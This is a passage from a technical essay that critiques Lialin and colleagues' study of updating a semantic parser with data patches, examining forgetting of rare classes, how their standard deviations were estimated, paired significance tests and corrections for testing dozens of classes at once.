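Lialin and colleagues counted how many training steps each method needed to come within two standard deviations of the retrained parser, as a share of the steps for full retraining (28,000 on TOP). The fastest method took 3% on the organiser and school splits, 10% on weather, 16% on dish, 26% on event names and 29% on routes. These results are more mixed than the claim in the abstract that the method matches a new model's performance in less than 10% of the training time. The saving in time was also somewhat smaller than the saving in steps. Where the number of steps fell thirtyfold, training time fell about twentyfold, partly because the parser had to stop for evaluation. The target is also easier to reach for a small class, because its score has a larger standard deviation.

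No method was consistently the fastest. EWC with old data was quickest on the organiser split, but on Path 99 neither version of EWC ever matched the retrained parser, while plain sampling and replay did. This is probably because EWC holds the weights near their old values. The old model barely recognised routes, and learning a class almost from nothing requires larger changes to the weights.

Lialin and colleagues tried freezing parts of the network during the update to keep the new model from drifting far from the old one. They froze the encoder (the part that reads the query), the decoder (the part that writes the parse), the output layers, and combinations of these. All of these did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and the worst was freezing both the encoder and the decoder and training only the output layers. They conclude that the parser needs new features to learn a weak class, and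 can't do it just by reweighting the features it already has.

That is a change from the first version of the study, in which they recommended freezing the encoder or using Move Norm when a team has only part of its old data. The rewritten study is more negative about freezing, so it seems best to disregard the earlier advice. They had already found in 2020 that Move Norm needs careful tuning. It helped on Path 99 but made little difference on Name Event 95. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't help, and large amounts hurt the classes that were scarce in the patch.

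Their advice on old data holds up better. In 2020 they recommended using 20–30% of the old data if the team draws a new sample in every pass, and 30–50% otherwise. The later results suggest less can be enough, since using about 10% of the old data matched full retraining on the organiser split. Routes were again the hard case and needed 50% in the first version.

A larger patch also caused more forgetting in the tests on Path 99, because each pass over it changes the weights more times. When the target class was very rare in the old data, even about a hundred new examples made a big difference. This suggests that a team with a large patch might do better by trying part of it first.

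### From weighted degradation to a count of classes

Most of the recipes that reused old data did about as well as one another on exact match and on the target class, so Lialin and colleagues asked how much each had damaged the other classes.

The first version of the study reported two totals. Relative Improvement combines the gains of the classes that got better, and Relative Degradation combines the losses of those that got worse. Separating them improves on exact match because a gain in one class can no longer cancel a loss in another.

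However, Lialin and colleagues weighted both totals by class frequency. This brings back much of the original problem, because several rare classes could collapse and Relative Degradation would still be small. The date-and-time slot has about 13,200 examples in TOP, and the school intent has about 180 in the training data, so a total failure on school requests would add about as much to Relative Degradation as a 1.4% loss on dates and times. They note that Relative Degradation can be large only if frequent classes get worse.

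In their early results on Path 99, the degradation was much smaller than the improvement, even without any old data. They suggest that this may be peculiar to parsing, since every training example contains some frequent classes. The parser therefore kept training on the classes that dominate the measure, so these results could hide degradation in the rarer classes, which the measure gives little weight.

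They also found forgetting when the new data were a random part of the dataset, not skewed towards particular classes. The old models had trained on 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of the data. Those that had seen more tended to degrade more afterwards, which makes sense, since a better model has more accuracy to lose. These models also needed more of the old data, up to half of it, to match full retraining.

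In the March 2021 version, they counted degraded classes instead. A class is degraded if its TP-F1 falls by more than two standard deviations, which they estimated from the test set. Each class counts once, however common it is.

Methods with similar exact match and similar scores on the target class left quite different numbers of degraded classes. The count fell when training used both EWC and old data, and EWC with sampling had the lowest count in five of the six splits. On the organiser split, EWC reduced the count to zero when training included at least 10% of the old data.

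The study's main evidence for hidden losses is fairly thin. Lialin and colleagues chart the number of degraded classes, but they don't name the classes or give the size of each loss. A class that lost a few points counts the same as one that failed completely. Without the names, readers can't check whether the degraded classes share an intent, in which case a single fault might explain several of them. With 61 classes in TOP, a few may also have been counted as degraded by chance.

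They also seem to have trained each updated parser only once, since they list a single random seed in their settings. In *Reducing Model Churn*, Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022) measured how much the seed can matter by training a similar but smaller parser ten times on the same data, changing only the seed. On TOP, the ten parsers averaged 80.7% exact match, but all ten were right on only 70.3% of the queries. So on average, about one query in ten was right in a given run but wrong in at least one of the others. On SNIPS, the two figures were 86.9% and 77.1%.

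Fine-tuning runs that start from the same old model probably vary less than this. They still differ in the order of the examples and in which old examples they draw, so a small difference between two recipes in the number of degraded classes could disappear with another seed. A result that holds in five of six splits is harder to attribute to luck. I trust the count for any one split less than the general finding that EWC with sampling does less damage.

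Retraining from scratch also breaks some queries. Cai and colleagues trained one parser on four-fifths of the TOP training data and another on all of it. Exact match rose from 85.0% to 85.7%, but 3.0% of the test queries went from right to wrong. So a few degraded classes after fine-tuning are not necessarily a reason to retrain, because retraining might have degraded some too.

Li and colleagues criticise the study for looking only at the original training and a single update. Lialin and colleagues had themselves listed repeated updates as future work. A product may need dozens of patches, and a loss too small to notice in one could build up over several. Li and colleagues trained a parser on a longer series of tasks and report a speedup of three to six times over retraining.

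They also looked at which parts of the first task the parser forgets, which Lialin and colleagues had left open. Their parser builds its output from small steps called parse actions. As it learned later tasks, they tracked the probability it assigned to the correct actions on the first task's training examples. The two actions it forgot most easily appeared only in the first task. Some actions that later tasks shared were more probable at the end than at the start. If voice-assistant parsers behave the same way, the classes most at risk from a patch are those missing from it. These will often be rare classes, whose losses barely affect exact match.

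## What does a standard deviation from resampling the test set measure?

Before calling a rare class degraded, a team needs to know how large a drop could come just from which queries happened to be in the test set. Lialin and colleagues set the threshold at two standard deviations and said they estimated the deviation by "bootstrapping". But the two versions of their study describe two different procedures, neither of which is the bootstrap, and the results of the two differ by a factor of four.

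### The bootstrap for one class

The team runs both models on the *N* test queries once and saves the outputs. Then it does the following:

1. Draw *N* queries from the test set at random, with replacement. Some will come up twice or more, and about 37% won't come up at all.
2. Score the class for the old model and the updated model on this same draw, and record the difference.
3. Repeat the first two steps some thousands of times.
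4. Take the standard deviation of the recorded differences.

The standard deviation estimates the standard error of the change in the class's score. The team has only one test set, so it treats that set as if it were the whole population of requests and draws new test sets from it. Neither model has to run again, so even 10,000 draws take little compute.

The estimate also depends on how well the test set represents the queries it stands in for. Crowd workers wrote the queries in TOP, so a bootstrap on TOP estimates how much a score would vary between test sets written by similar workers. It doesn't include any error that arises if real users phrase their requests differently.

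Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because a formula gives the same answer. He makes an exception for complicated scores, and the F1 of a class is one. F1 depends partly on precision, which falls when the parser produces the class where it doesn't belong. These false positives can occur in queries that don't contain the class. Drawing only from queries that do contain it would leave out many of them, so the draws have to come from the whole test set.

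Queries are a better unit to resample than paths, even though Tree-Path F1 counts paths. The paths in one query tend to be right or wrong together, and a wrong outermost intent breaks all of them. If every query had four paths that always succeeded or failed together, treating them as independent observations would halve the standard error. The queries are also the same for both models, while there is no fixed list of paths to draw from, because each model can produce paths that appear neither in the reference nor in the other model's output.

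Miller shows how much this grouping can matter. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions based on only 588 passages. The standard error of one model's score was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%. The same problem arises if a parser's test set contains ten rewordings of a single request. The team should then resample whole groups of rewordings.

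### Paired and unpaired comparisons

In the second step, the team scores both models on the same draw because the models tend to fail on the same hard queries. A draw with many hard queries lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect. This is a paired comparison, whereas an unpaired one treats the two scores as if they came from separate test sets.

Take class C from the earlier example, which fell from 160 right answers out of 200 to 140. Suppose that the update broke 30 queries and fixed 10. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the team can skip the redrawing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that with enough flips, the bootstrap and the much older sign test reduce to the same calculation:

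*z* = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) = (30 − 10) / √40 ≈ 3.2

Here *z* is the loss in standard errors. If the update had made no difference to C, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and 30 or more losses out of 40 flips would happen about once in 900 tries.

The unpaired calculation uses only the two scores. The old score has a standard error of 2.8 points and the new one 3.2, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.8² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.3 points. The loss of 10 points is 2.3 standard errors, and a loss that large would happen by chance about once in 100 tries. The unpaired test makes the same evidence look about nine times weaker than the paired test does.

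The number of flips matters as well as the net loss. With 20 losses and no gains, C's score falls by the same 10 points, but *z* rises to 4.5. With 60 losses and 40 gains, *z* is only 2.0, lower than in the unpaired test. Here the two models fail on different queries more often than chance would predict, so pairing increases the standard error. A reader with only the two published scores can't tell these cases apart.

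The general formula, which Miller also gives, uses the correlation ρ between the two models' results on the same queries:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2ρ × SE_old × SE_new)

For class C, with 30 losses and 10 gains, ρ is about 0.49. Miller gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this is a mistake, because his formula gives 1/12, a cut of half.

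A correlation near 0.5 seems typical of language models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models with similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation may be higher for parsers trained on the same task. For the TOP parsers that Cai and colleagues trained on different amounts of data, the published scores and flip rate imply a correlation of about 0.73.

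### What Lialin and colleagues calculated

In both versions of the study, Lialin and colleagues divide the test set into five equal parts, or folds, and take the standard deviation of five scores. In the first version, they compute each score on the whole test set except one fold. In the rewrite, they describe computing each score on a single fold.

Neither number is *s*, the standard error of the score on the full test set. For an average such as exact match, the score on one fold, which has a fifth of the queries, has a standard error of √5 × *s*, or about 2.24*s*. The folds don't overlap, so the standard deviation of their five scores estimates 2.24*s*.

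Now let *m* be the score on the whole test set and *f* the score on one fold. Leaving that fold out gives a score of

(5*m* − *f*)/4 = *m* + (*m* − *f*)/4

The score without the fold is therefore only a quarter as far from *m* as the fold's own score. A smaller distance is expected because any two of these reduced test sets share three-quarters of their queries. The standard deviation also shrinks to a quarter, from 2.24*s* to about 0.56*s*.

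So the first version's method gives a little over half the true standard error, and the rewrite's method gives more than twice it. Multiplying the first result by 1.79 (which gives a standard method called the jackknife) or dividing the second by 2.24 corrects the estimate. These factors are approximate for F1, which isn't a simple average.

The first version's reported exact match of 0.801 ± 0.003 on TOP's validation set can serve as a check. According to Gupta and colleagues, that set has 4,462 queries. Their annotators marked 9.14% of the whole dataset as unsupported, and some later researchers seem to have dropped those queries. *Semantic Parsing in Task-Oriented Dialog with Recursive Insertion-based Encoder* (2021), for example, uses a validation set of 4,032. The table below gives the standard deviation expected from each method for both sizes.

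| Method | 4,462 queries | 4,032 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one fold at a time | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| Bootstrap (the true standard error) | 0.0060 | 0.0063 |
| Scoring each fold separately | 0.0134 | 0.0141 |

The reported 0.003 fits the first row. A real bootstrap with thousands of draws would have given 0.006. Separate folds would give a result as low as 0.003 less than 1% of the time, even though a standard deviation of only five numbers is imprecise. The first version also reports deviations of at most 0.003 for four other parsers with exact match between 0.74 and 0.81, where separate folds should have given at least 0.009. The first version's description of its method is therefore almost certainly accurate.

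It is less clear how Lialin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for the rewrite, where they counted degraded classes. They may have switched to separate folds, or kept the old calculation and described it differently. *Incremental Retraining for Semantic Parsing*, Guitaricet's guide to the study's public code, gives the commands for training and retraining but no method for computing the deviation. The guide recommends the first version's batch size of 192, while the rewrite used 112, so it may not cover the later experiments.

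The uncertainty also affects the study's results on speed, because the target was to come within two standard deviations of full retraining. For a parser with 82% exact match on TOP's 9,042 test queries, that means within 0.5 points if the standard deviation comes from leaving out one fold at a time, but within 1.8 points, a much easier target, if it comes from scoring the folds separately.

### How often the two-sigma rule gives a false alarm

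A false alarm is a class that the rule counts as degraded although its true score has not changed. The false alarm rate depends on which standard deviation the rule uses. Suppose the old and new scores are independent and each have a standard error of *s*. Their difference has a standard error of √2 × *s*, or 1.41*s*. Leaving out one fold at a time gives a standard deviation of 0.56*s*, so the threshold is 2 × 0.56*s* = 1.12*s*, or 0.79 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone produces a drop at least that large 21% of the time.

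A footnote in the first version compares the two models using the sum of their deviations. This doubles the threshold and lowers the false-alarm rate to 5.7%. With separate folds and one deviation, the rate is 0.08%.

| Rule | Threshold | False alarms, independent scores | False alarms, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one fold out, one deviation | 1.12*s* | 21% | 13% |
| Leave one fold out, both deviations added | 2.24*s* | 5.7% | 1.3% |
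| Separate folds, one deviation | 4.47*s* | 0.08% | 0.0004% |
| Two standard errors of the difference | 2.83*s* or 2.00*s* | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The last column accounts for pairing. When the models' results are correlated, the difference between their scores varies less, so a fixed threshold produces fewer false alarms. At the correlation of 0.73 from the TOP parsers, the 21% false-alarm rate falls to about 6%. But the first three rules don't use the correlation to set their thresholds, so they can't detect smaller losses when the models agree more. A threshold based on the standard error of the difference falls from 2.83*s* at zero correlation to 2.00*s* at a correlation of 0.5, and its false-alarm rate stays the same.

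These rates assume the standard deviation is exact, but an estimate from only five folds will often be too small by chance. Allowing for this increases the lowest rates by the largest factor. For independent scores, the 21% becomes about 24%, the 5.7% becomes about 8%, and the 0.08% becomes 1.7%, about twenty times higher.

The old model's score on class C has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a drop must exceed 3.2 points to be significant under the first rule, 6.8 under the second, and 12.6 under the third. C's 10-point drop therefore counts as degradation under the first two rules but not the third, although the paired test finds strong evidence of a loss.

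This makes the study's counts of degraded classes hard to interpret. If Lialin and colleagues left out one fold at a time, many of the classes they counted may not have got worse at all. If they scored the folds separately, nearly every class they counted probably did get worse, but they will have missed many smaller losses. The organiser split gives weak evidence that they scored the folds separately, because EWC with some old data left no degraded classes there. That would be surprising if each unchanged class had a 21% chance of a false alarm, but less so if the updated parser agreed closely with the old one, as EWC is meant to ensure.

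The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the counts, because Lialin and colleagues presumably used the same rule for every method. But under a fixed threshold, a method that changes more answers at random will have more false alarms, even if it does no more damage on average. Part of EWC's advantage could come from having fewer false alarms.

### Classes with only a few test queries

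The bootstrap fails when a class is very rare. Suppose the old parser gets all eight of a class's test queries right. Every resample of those queries also scores eight out of eight, so the standard deviation is zero, as is the standard error from the usual formula. If the team sets its threshold at two of the old model's standard deviations, a single wrong answer after the update will count as a significant loss. Yet a parser that is right only 80% of the time on that kind of request would get all eight right about 17% of the time.

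Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula when there are many questions.) They generated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The formula's intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests, including for F1 and for paired comparisons.

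They recommend two alternative intervals for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval (1927) doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is right. For eight correct answers out of eight, it runs from 68% to 100%. The Bayesian interval comes from treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updating on the results. For the same eight answers, it runs from 66% to 99.7%.

The Bayesian method also works for F1. The team counts true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, adds one to each count, draws many sets of plausible rates from the matching Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 for each set. With eight true positives and no errors, the 95% interval for F1 runs from 0.71 to 0.99. The top of the interval is below the observed score of 1, which shows how much the starting assumption matters with so little data. The method assumes that each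 query falls into exactly one of the four groups, so it would need changes for a slot that can appear twice in a query.

Paired tests have the same problem. Suppose the update breaks three of the eight queries and fixes none. The score falls by 37.5 points with a bootstrap standard error of 17 points, so the drop is 2.2 standard errors and passes the two-sigma threshold. But the exact sign test treats each changed result as a fair coin toss, and three out of three would be losses one time in eight, so the evidence is weak. The update would have to break five of the eight and fix none for that probability to fall below 5%.

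Wang suggests that the normal approximation works once there are more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a cut-off because it depends too much on the case. For a paired test, the number of flips is a better guide than the number of queries, since queries on which the models agree don't enter the calculation. The exact sign test takes no more effort than the normal approximation, so a team comparing right and wrong answers might as well always use it.

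Scoring folds separately is even less suited to rare classes. If eight queries are spread at random over five folds, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one fold will have none, which leaves the parser's recall on that fold undefined. Lialin and colleagues suggested that the high variance on the school and dish splits came from having too few test examples of the target class. If school requests are as common in TOP's test set as in its training data, the test set has about 50, or ten per fold.

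### Test queries, training seeds and random decoding

Resampling the test set estimates only the noise from the choice of test queries. It doesn't capture noise from the training seed, which determines the order of the examples and, when training from scratch, some of the starting weights. It also doesn't capture noise from decoding, where a language model usually picks each next word partly at random and so can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

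Wang calls the noise from the choice of questions data noise and the noise from varying answers prediction noise. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Running the same test again does not reveal data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. If both models always give the same answers, repeating the test will produce the same scores every time, with a standard deviation of zero. But a different set of 100 questions could easily change either score by five, so there is no good reason to think the second model is better.

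Parsers usually output the most probable parse, so decoding adds no noise. For language models, decoding noise is often larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from random answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from random answers. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Random answers also affect comparisons on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that of 329 questions whose result changed between two versions of Llama in a single run, 83 showed no reliable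 change over ten runs.

Miller advises against removing this noise by always taking the model's most probable answer, because that may just shift the noise to the choice of questions. A question the model has a 60% chance of getting right might become a certain success, and one with a 40% chance might become a certain failure. The questions then differ more from one another, and in Miller's example the variance due to the choice of questions triples. The practice also tests the model in a setting that its users may not have.

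A bootstrap on one answer per query already includes decoding noise, because each answer is a separate random draw. It doesn't include variation from the training seed, because one seed affects every answer the model gives, and resampling the queries doesn't change the seed. Measuring that variation requires training the model several times with different seeds.

In the first version of their study, Lialin and colleagues trained with five different seeds and found a spread similar to the one from their "bootstrapping". Their resampled deviation was only about 0.56 of the true standard error, so a similar spread across seeds would be only about half as large as the noise from the choice of test queries. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that either number can stand in for the other. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate, since the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to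 2.9 times the measured one.

Even if the sampling error equalled the spread between seeds, that would hold only for that test set. With four times as many test queries, the sampling error would halve, but the spread between seeds would probably fall by less, because some training runs do produce better parsers than others. For a rare class, the sampling error is many times larger than for exact match over the whole test set, and the spread between seeds may not grow by the same factor.

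Wang checked the relationship by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds made no difference, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on nq, a question-answering benchmark, so some seeds did produce better models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the share was below 5%. A team that used the spread between seeds as its only measure of noise would set the wrong threshold on both benchmarks.

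The relevant sources of noise depend on the decision. A team deciding whether to release an updated model needs to know whether that particular model is worse on a class of requests. It therefore needs to estimate the error from sampling test queries, plus any from random decoding, but not the variation between training seeds, because users will get the model already trained. A team choosing between training methods, such as EWC and plain replay, also needs to run each method with several seeds, because the next update will be a new training run.

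## How should dozens of classes be tested at once?

TOP has 61 classes (25 intents and 36 slots), so a team that tests each of them has 61 chances to flag a class that hasn't changed or miss one that has got worse. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed losses. This trade-off is worst for rare classes because they have few test queries.

### How many classes look degraded by chance

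The expected number of false alarms is the number of unchanged classes times the false-alarm rate for one class. The two-sigma rule that Lialin and colleagues used has a false-alarm rate of 21%, 5.7% or 0.08%, depending on how they calculated the standard deviation and whether they added the deviations of both models. If an update changed none of the 61 classes, the rule would wrongly flag an average of about 13, 3.5 or 0.05 classes as degraded. Ten flagged classes would be fewer than expected by chance at the first rate, but strong evidence of damage at the other two.

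The figure of 13 also assumes that the two models' results are unrelated. If the results agree as closely as those of the TOP parsers that Cai and colleagues trained, the expected count falls to about 4.

A raw count of degraded classes needs a baseline. One way to get it is to train the same model twice on the same data with different seeds, then count how many classes the rule for detecting degradation flags between the two runs. If it flags eight classes there and ten after an update, the update may have done no damage.

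Scores for single classes vary a lot between runs. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* reports that differences in software and hardware execution alone made identical training runs differ by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and by up to 52.4% on one class. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier ten times on each of two datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy on the most variable class was 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 23 times on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

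Small test samples explain much of the extra variation in class scores. Each CIFAR-10 class has a tenth of the test images, so its score should vary about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much as the overall score, even if no class is especially unstable. For CIFAR-100 the factor is 10, and the most variable of the hundred classes will be well above that by chance alone.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a similar effect in overall accuracy. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and split the test set in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was luck. If single classes behave the same way, most of the classes that a rule flags when comparing two runs are false alarms. Fine-tuning BERT-large, however, produced models that really differed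 in quality, while fine-tuning BERT-base did not.

Two runs from scratch may also set the baseline too high, because a fine-tuned model usually stays closer to the old one. A better baseline would come from fine-tuning the old model on a random sample of its own training data, for as many steps as the real update, and comparing the result with the old model. Repeating this several times would help, since a single comparison gives only one count.

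### An example from model compression

An influential study of compression, which shrinks a trained network or reduces the compute needed to run it, shows why a baseline is needed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether the small loss in overall accuracy fell evenly on all classes. They tested pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

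They trained 30 networks for each condition. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They compared the 30 values from the compressed networks with the 30 from uncompressed ones using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if compression had no effect on the class's relative accuracy. They flagged the class if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

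| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 |

At 50% pruning, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the test flagged 170 classes. Hooker and colleagues mention no correction for running 1,000 tests, which would flag about 50 classes by chance at a threshold of 0.05. So up to 50 of the 170 may be false alarms, but chance doesn't explain at least 120 or so.

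The 58 classes flagged for float16, however, are close to the number expected by chance, because the count of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 7 if the tests were independent. Halving the precision of the weights hardly changes a network's answers, and the study describes training a separate set of networks for each compression method. If that includes float16, this row is in effect a baseline that compares two sets of runs of nearly the same model.

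The float16 row is also a useful baseline for the study's other main measure. Hooker and colleagues counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common answer among the uncompressed ones. There were 2,193 such images at 50% pruning, compared with 2,019 with float16. The count rises clearly above this baseline only at higher levels of pruning, to 3,073 and then 5,136.

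On CIFAR-10, the test flagged one class out of ten at 30% pruning, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. Hooker and colleagues suspect the network had enough spare capacity for this simpler task. But ten tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence that pruning affected any class.

Later work supports the main finding that compression affects some groups more than others. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2022) traces the differences to the size of each group's gradients and the group's distance from the decision boundary. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes earlier evidence that pruning may lower recall more for underrepresented classes.

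These results concern compression, and fine-tuning on a data patch changes a model for different reasons. But with fine-tuning too, a small change in overall accuracy can accompany changes in many classes, and some flagged classes will be false alarms.

The test itself applies less well. It compares each class's change in accuracy with the overall change, in either direction. At 90% pruning, overall accuracy fell by 4.1 points, so a class that lost nothing would count as a relative gain, and a class that lost 4.1 points would look unaffected. A product team needs to know whether the class itself got worse. The test also compares two training methods over 30 runs each, while the team has one updated model. All the networks were evaluated on the same test images, about 50 per class, so extra training runs don't reduce the error from the choice of images.

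### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

A baseline shows whether the number of flagged classes is unusually high, but it doesn't show which flags are real losses and which are false alarms. The team needs a stricter threshold for each class to tell them apart.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 61 classes, a class counts as degraded only if its p-value is at most 0.05/61, or about 0.00082. This keeps the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across the classes, at or below 5%, no matter how the class scores are correlated.

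Class C in the earlier example lost 30 queries and gained 10. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.0011, just above the corrected threshold. With 31 losses and 9 gains, the p-value would be 0.0003, which is below the threshold. The normal approximation for 30 losses and 10 gains gives 0.0008, which is just below it. A class with a p-value this close to the threshold, on either side, is worth examining further.

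Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that avoiding even one false alarm is often stricter than necessary. Their method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. (If the test flags nothing, the share counts as zero.) For *m* classes and a chosen rate *q*, the team does the following:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
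2. Find the highest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most (*i*/*m*) × *q*.
3. Flag the class at that rank and every class above it in the list.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their method with a trial of two heart-attack treatments. It made 15 comparisons, and the five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Three results are significant under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The Benjamini–Hochberg method adds the fourth, for deaths in hospital, because its p-value is below (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.0133. None of the larger p-values meets its own threshold.

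With 61 classes and *q* = 5%, class C passes if at least one other class has a p-value of 0.0016 or less. If no class has got worse, the method raises any false flags in at most 5% of updates. The threshold becomes easier to meet only when several classes show strong evidence of a loss.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg as the default for reporting which of many tests are significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it because 60 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms by chance.

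Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the method to flag groups of people for whom a model does badly. They accept some false flags because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that the model works for it. The same reasoning applies to a parser, because a false flag means somebody spends an hour reading outputs, while a missed loss means users' requests keep failing. A false discovery rate of 10%, which Cherian and Candès use in one example, seems reasonable for deciding which classes to investigate. However, if every class must pass before an update is released, the tests need no correction for the number of classes, as Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

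These corrections account only for the tests that the team reports. If it tries several scores, thresholds and ways of grouping the classes, then reports only the most interesting result, it has run many more tests than the correction covers. The team should make these choices before looking at the results.

### Correlated classes and the largest drop

Class scores in a parser are correlated, partly because a single mistake can lower the Tree-Path F1 of several classes. Classes that often appear in the same queries also share much of the sampling noise from the choice of test set.

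Correlation between classes makes false alarms cluster without changing their expected number. One update might produce none and the next a dozen, whereas the count would be steadier if the classes were independent.

It also makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain that strongly correlated tests carry only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests. Suppose that the 61 classes formed 20 groups, with identical results within each group and independent results between groups. The right threshold would then be

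1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

This is about three times Bonferroni's 0.00082, and class C would pass easily. Real classes don't form such neat groups, but the team can estimate the effect of their correlation by bootstrapping the largest drop:

1. For each class, divide the observed drop by its standard error.
2. Redraw the test queries with replacement and score every class for both models on the same draw.
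3. For each class, subtract the observed drop from the new one and divide by the standard error. Record only the largest result among all the classes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times and find the value that the largest result exceeds in 5% of draws.
5. Flag every class whose observed drop, in standard errors, is above that value.

Subtracting the observed drop leaves only the noise, so the cut-off reflects how large the worst of 61 drops tends to be by chance. Like Bonferroni, this method controls the probability of any false alarm, but it does so approximately and accounts for the correlations. The cut-off would be about 3.1 standard errors for 61 independent classes and 2.8 for the 20 groups above. Class C's drop is about 3.2 standard errors, so it would exceed both cut-offs.

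*Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes a refinement by Romano and Wolf in which the team sets aside the classes it has flagged, calculates a new cut-off for the rest, and repeats until it flags no more. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) points out that using the largest drop has a practical advantage over Bonferroni, which needs an accurate estimate of the extreme tail for each class. With 1,000 draws, fewer than one on average would fall beyond a threshold of 0.00082. Using the largest drop requires only its 95th percentile, which 1,000 draws estimate fairly well.

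Rare classes are a problem here too, because the method divides by a standard error that the bootstrap estimates poorly when there are few queries. Cherian and Candès therefore use a more cautious scale for groups below a minimum size, which is 1% of the test data in their examples. In TOP's test set, that is about 90 queries. The intent for finding a school probably has about 50, so their formula would make its margin of error more than twice as wide as the usual scaling would.

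A permutation test doesn't need the standard errors. In each round, the team tosses a coin for every query to decide whether to swap the outputs of the old and updated models, then repeats the class tests and records the smallest p-value. After thousands of rounds, the team uses the 5th percentile of those p-values as the threshold. This procedure adapts the Westfall–Young method. Meinshausen and colleagues show that the method is close to the best possible single threshold when there are many tests, few real effects and correlation only within fairly small groups.

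The same swaps can show how many classes a two-sigma rule would flag by chance. This estimate takes the correlations into account and needs no extra training, but it doesn't include the variation between training seeds, so it complements a comparison of two runs.

*Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) states that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also depends on correlation, and holds for independent p-values and for a certain kind of positive dependence. Cherian and Candès prove that overlapping groups meet this condition in large samples when every answer is either right or wrong and the target score is known in advance. Their proof doesn't cover a comparison of two models, because each query can count as a loss, a gain or no change. An update might also fix one slot in a query and break another, which moves the two slots' scores in opposite directions.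 But Cherian and Candès expect the method to work beyond the cases they prove, and false flags stayed well below the limit in two experiments that violated their assumptions.

### What a test can detect in a rare class

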